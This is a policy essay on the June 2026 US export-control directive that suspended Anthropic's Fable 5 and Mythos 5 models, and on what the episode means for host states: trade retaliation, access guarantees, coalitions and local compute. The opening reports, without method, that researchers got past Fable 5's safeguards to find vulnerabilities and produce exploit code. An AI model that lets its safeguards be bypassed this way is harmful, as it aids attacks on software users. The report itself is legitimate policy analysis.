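On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

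On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before providing two of its models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

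The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later said that every model it tested, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

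The Commerce Department was also using its powers in a new way. It had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement immediately. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown points out that the department had previously advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that no such review was needed.

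The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fortune (2026) reports that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

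Sobhan (2026) writes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

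The episode shows how much more power a home state has than a host state. With one letter, the US government made a model unavailable worldwide within hours, and in less than three weeks it had obtained new safeguards and a promise of cooperation. Britain was not exempted even though it had no frontier AI law, and the first organisations to regain access were American.

Some European politicians called this power a "kill switch". Christakis rejects that description in *The Anthropic episode*. He argues that the US government may have had a legitimate security concern or may have overreacted, but was not deliberately targeting Europe. Americans lost access too, which supports his view. But the motive matters little to a business that depends on the model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe companies that had built the model into their work and had to stop mid-task.

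Commercial pressure limits how often a home state can do this. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and CEPA argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. Even so, the government intervened again that month by asking OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI did so.

### American retaliation against foreign technology rules

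A home state can also put pressure on the country that makes a rule. In February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. That June, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In December, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the country.

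The threats continued in 2026. In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, American lawmakers asked him to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Section 301 allows the US to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices that burden its commerce.

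Two days after that report, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump responded by ordering a Section 301 investigation into the EU (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

A trade specialist quoted in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai warns that tariffs may hurt European exporters that have nothing to do with technology (Feng, 2026). Suppose a country sells the United States €50 billion of goods a year. If sales stayed the same, an extra 10% tariff would add €5 billion to the cost of those goods, more than eight times the €600 million maximum fine in the earlier example. A finance minister might reasonably ask whether enforcing an AI law against one company was worth that risk.

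These threats don't always work. Trump had already threatened a Section 301 investigation in September 2025, after the EU fined Google €2.95 billion, but the Commission fined the company again ten months later. Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States, was in a much weaker position. No one can know how many cases European officials decided not to bring because they feared retaliation.

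The disputes over Canada's tax and Google's fines were not about the safety of frontier models. The US government might object less to a rule on weapons tests, since it holds back dangerous models itself. But it could still object if foreign officials wanted to inspect an unreleased American model or stop its sale, especially if they were more lenient with Chinese developers.

### Access guarantees

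A country can respond to the June episode by asking the home state for a promise about access. According to saanyaojha's *The AI Kill Switch*, France pushed at the G7 summit for a special route for "trusted partners". Woodward and Rogoyski propose agreements similar to those that protect energy supplies. The home state would publish its criteria for cutting off access, consult allies before doing so, make exceptions for them and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement.

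A contract cannot guarantee a foreign hospital continued access to a model, because the developer must obey its own government. A contract can still require notice where the law allows it, and help customers move to another model. Only the home government can promise not to use its export powers, and it may break even that promise in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. European countries built Galileo despite their alliance with the United States, because the United States could deny them GPS.

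A useful guarantee for host states would be that allied governments receive the evidence that a model is dangerous within a day or so, and that their cyber defence agencies keep access to it. This would also give host states some of the information they now lack. They shouldn't ask for access to every model regardless of risk, because a quick American response to a real danger protects their people too.

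The home state will want something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Other countries could bargain with what they supply, as the Netherlands could with ASML's machines, which are essential for making advanced chips. But threatening to withhold the machines could provoke the trade dispute that a guarantee is supposed to prevent.

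### Acting together

Seven countries that each provide 3% of a developer's revenue would together provide 21%. If they adopted one set of rules and accepted one set of evidence, the developer in the earlier calculation would gain €820 million by complying in all seven, whereas complying in only one would lose it €80 million. This assumes that the countries also share one maximum fine. If each country required its own tests, much of the advantage would disappear.

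Hacker and colleagues suggest that host states form coalitions to influence international technical standards. Each national standards body usually has one vote, so a small country can have more influence through standards than through a law it cannot enforce abroad. Hacker and colleagues also suggest that states build up their power as buyers of AI systems. Governments could combine the two ideas by buying models only from developers that meet the agreed standard.

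Ritchie thinks the EU, Canada, Australia and India would probably share Britain's interest in better regulation. The EU could contribute its market and legal powers, and Britain its testers. According to Hacker and colleagues, Britain had earmarked €116 million for its institute in 2024, compared with €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office.

A coalition needs a way to keep its members enforcing the rules. If one country quietly waived them, the developer might launch there first, and businesses elsewhere would complain that they were falling behind. The United States could also threaten members one at a time. EU countries have some protection from this because they make trade policy together, but Canada and Australia lack that protection. Members could agree in advance that they would all restrict a model if one of them found a serious danger, but governments would have to give up some control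 over their own markets.

### Substitutes and domestic capacity

A country can bargain harder if it has another model to use, such as the open-weight Kimi K3. A government that already has a copy of the weights can keep running the model whatever the developer or its home state decides. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing the weights locally instead of relying on a foreign company to host them.

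The copy is useful only if the country has enough computing power. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the United States was considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models, which could also make them harder for US allies to use.

An open-weight substitute can also undermine the purpose of a safety law. If Britain rejected an American model because its developer would not show its safety evidence, and hospitals switched to a Chinese model with even less evidence, Britain would be more independent but no safer. The regulator would have to apply the same standard to the substitute, at least when essential services used it.

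A country could avoid this problem by building a competing frontier model, but most lack the resources. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for a large frontier model to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts of power, while one frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much. National projects also often depend on the countries they are meant to provide independence from. About 70% of the projects in one index had a foreign partner, usually American.

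Running existing models is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a country between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars to build enough capacity for its government and essential services. They advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different frontier countries, keep an open-weight model in reserve and regularly practise switching critical work to it. A hospital that had done this before June 2026 might have had a worse model for 19 days, but it could have kept working. Its government could also have refused a developer's terms, and the hospital would still have had a model to use.
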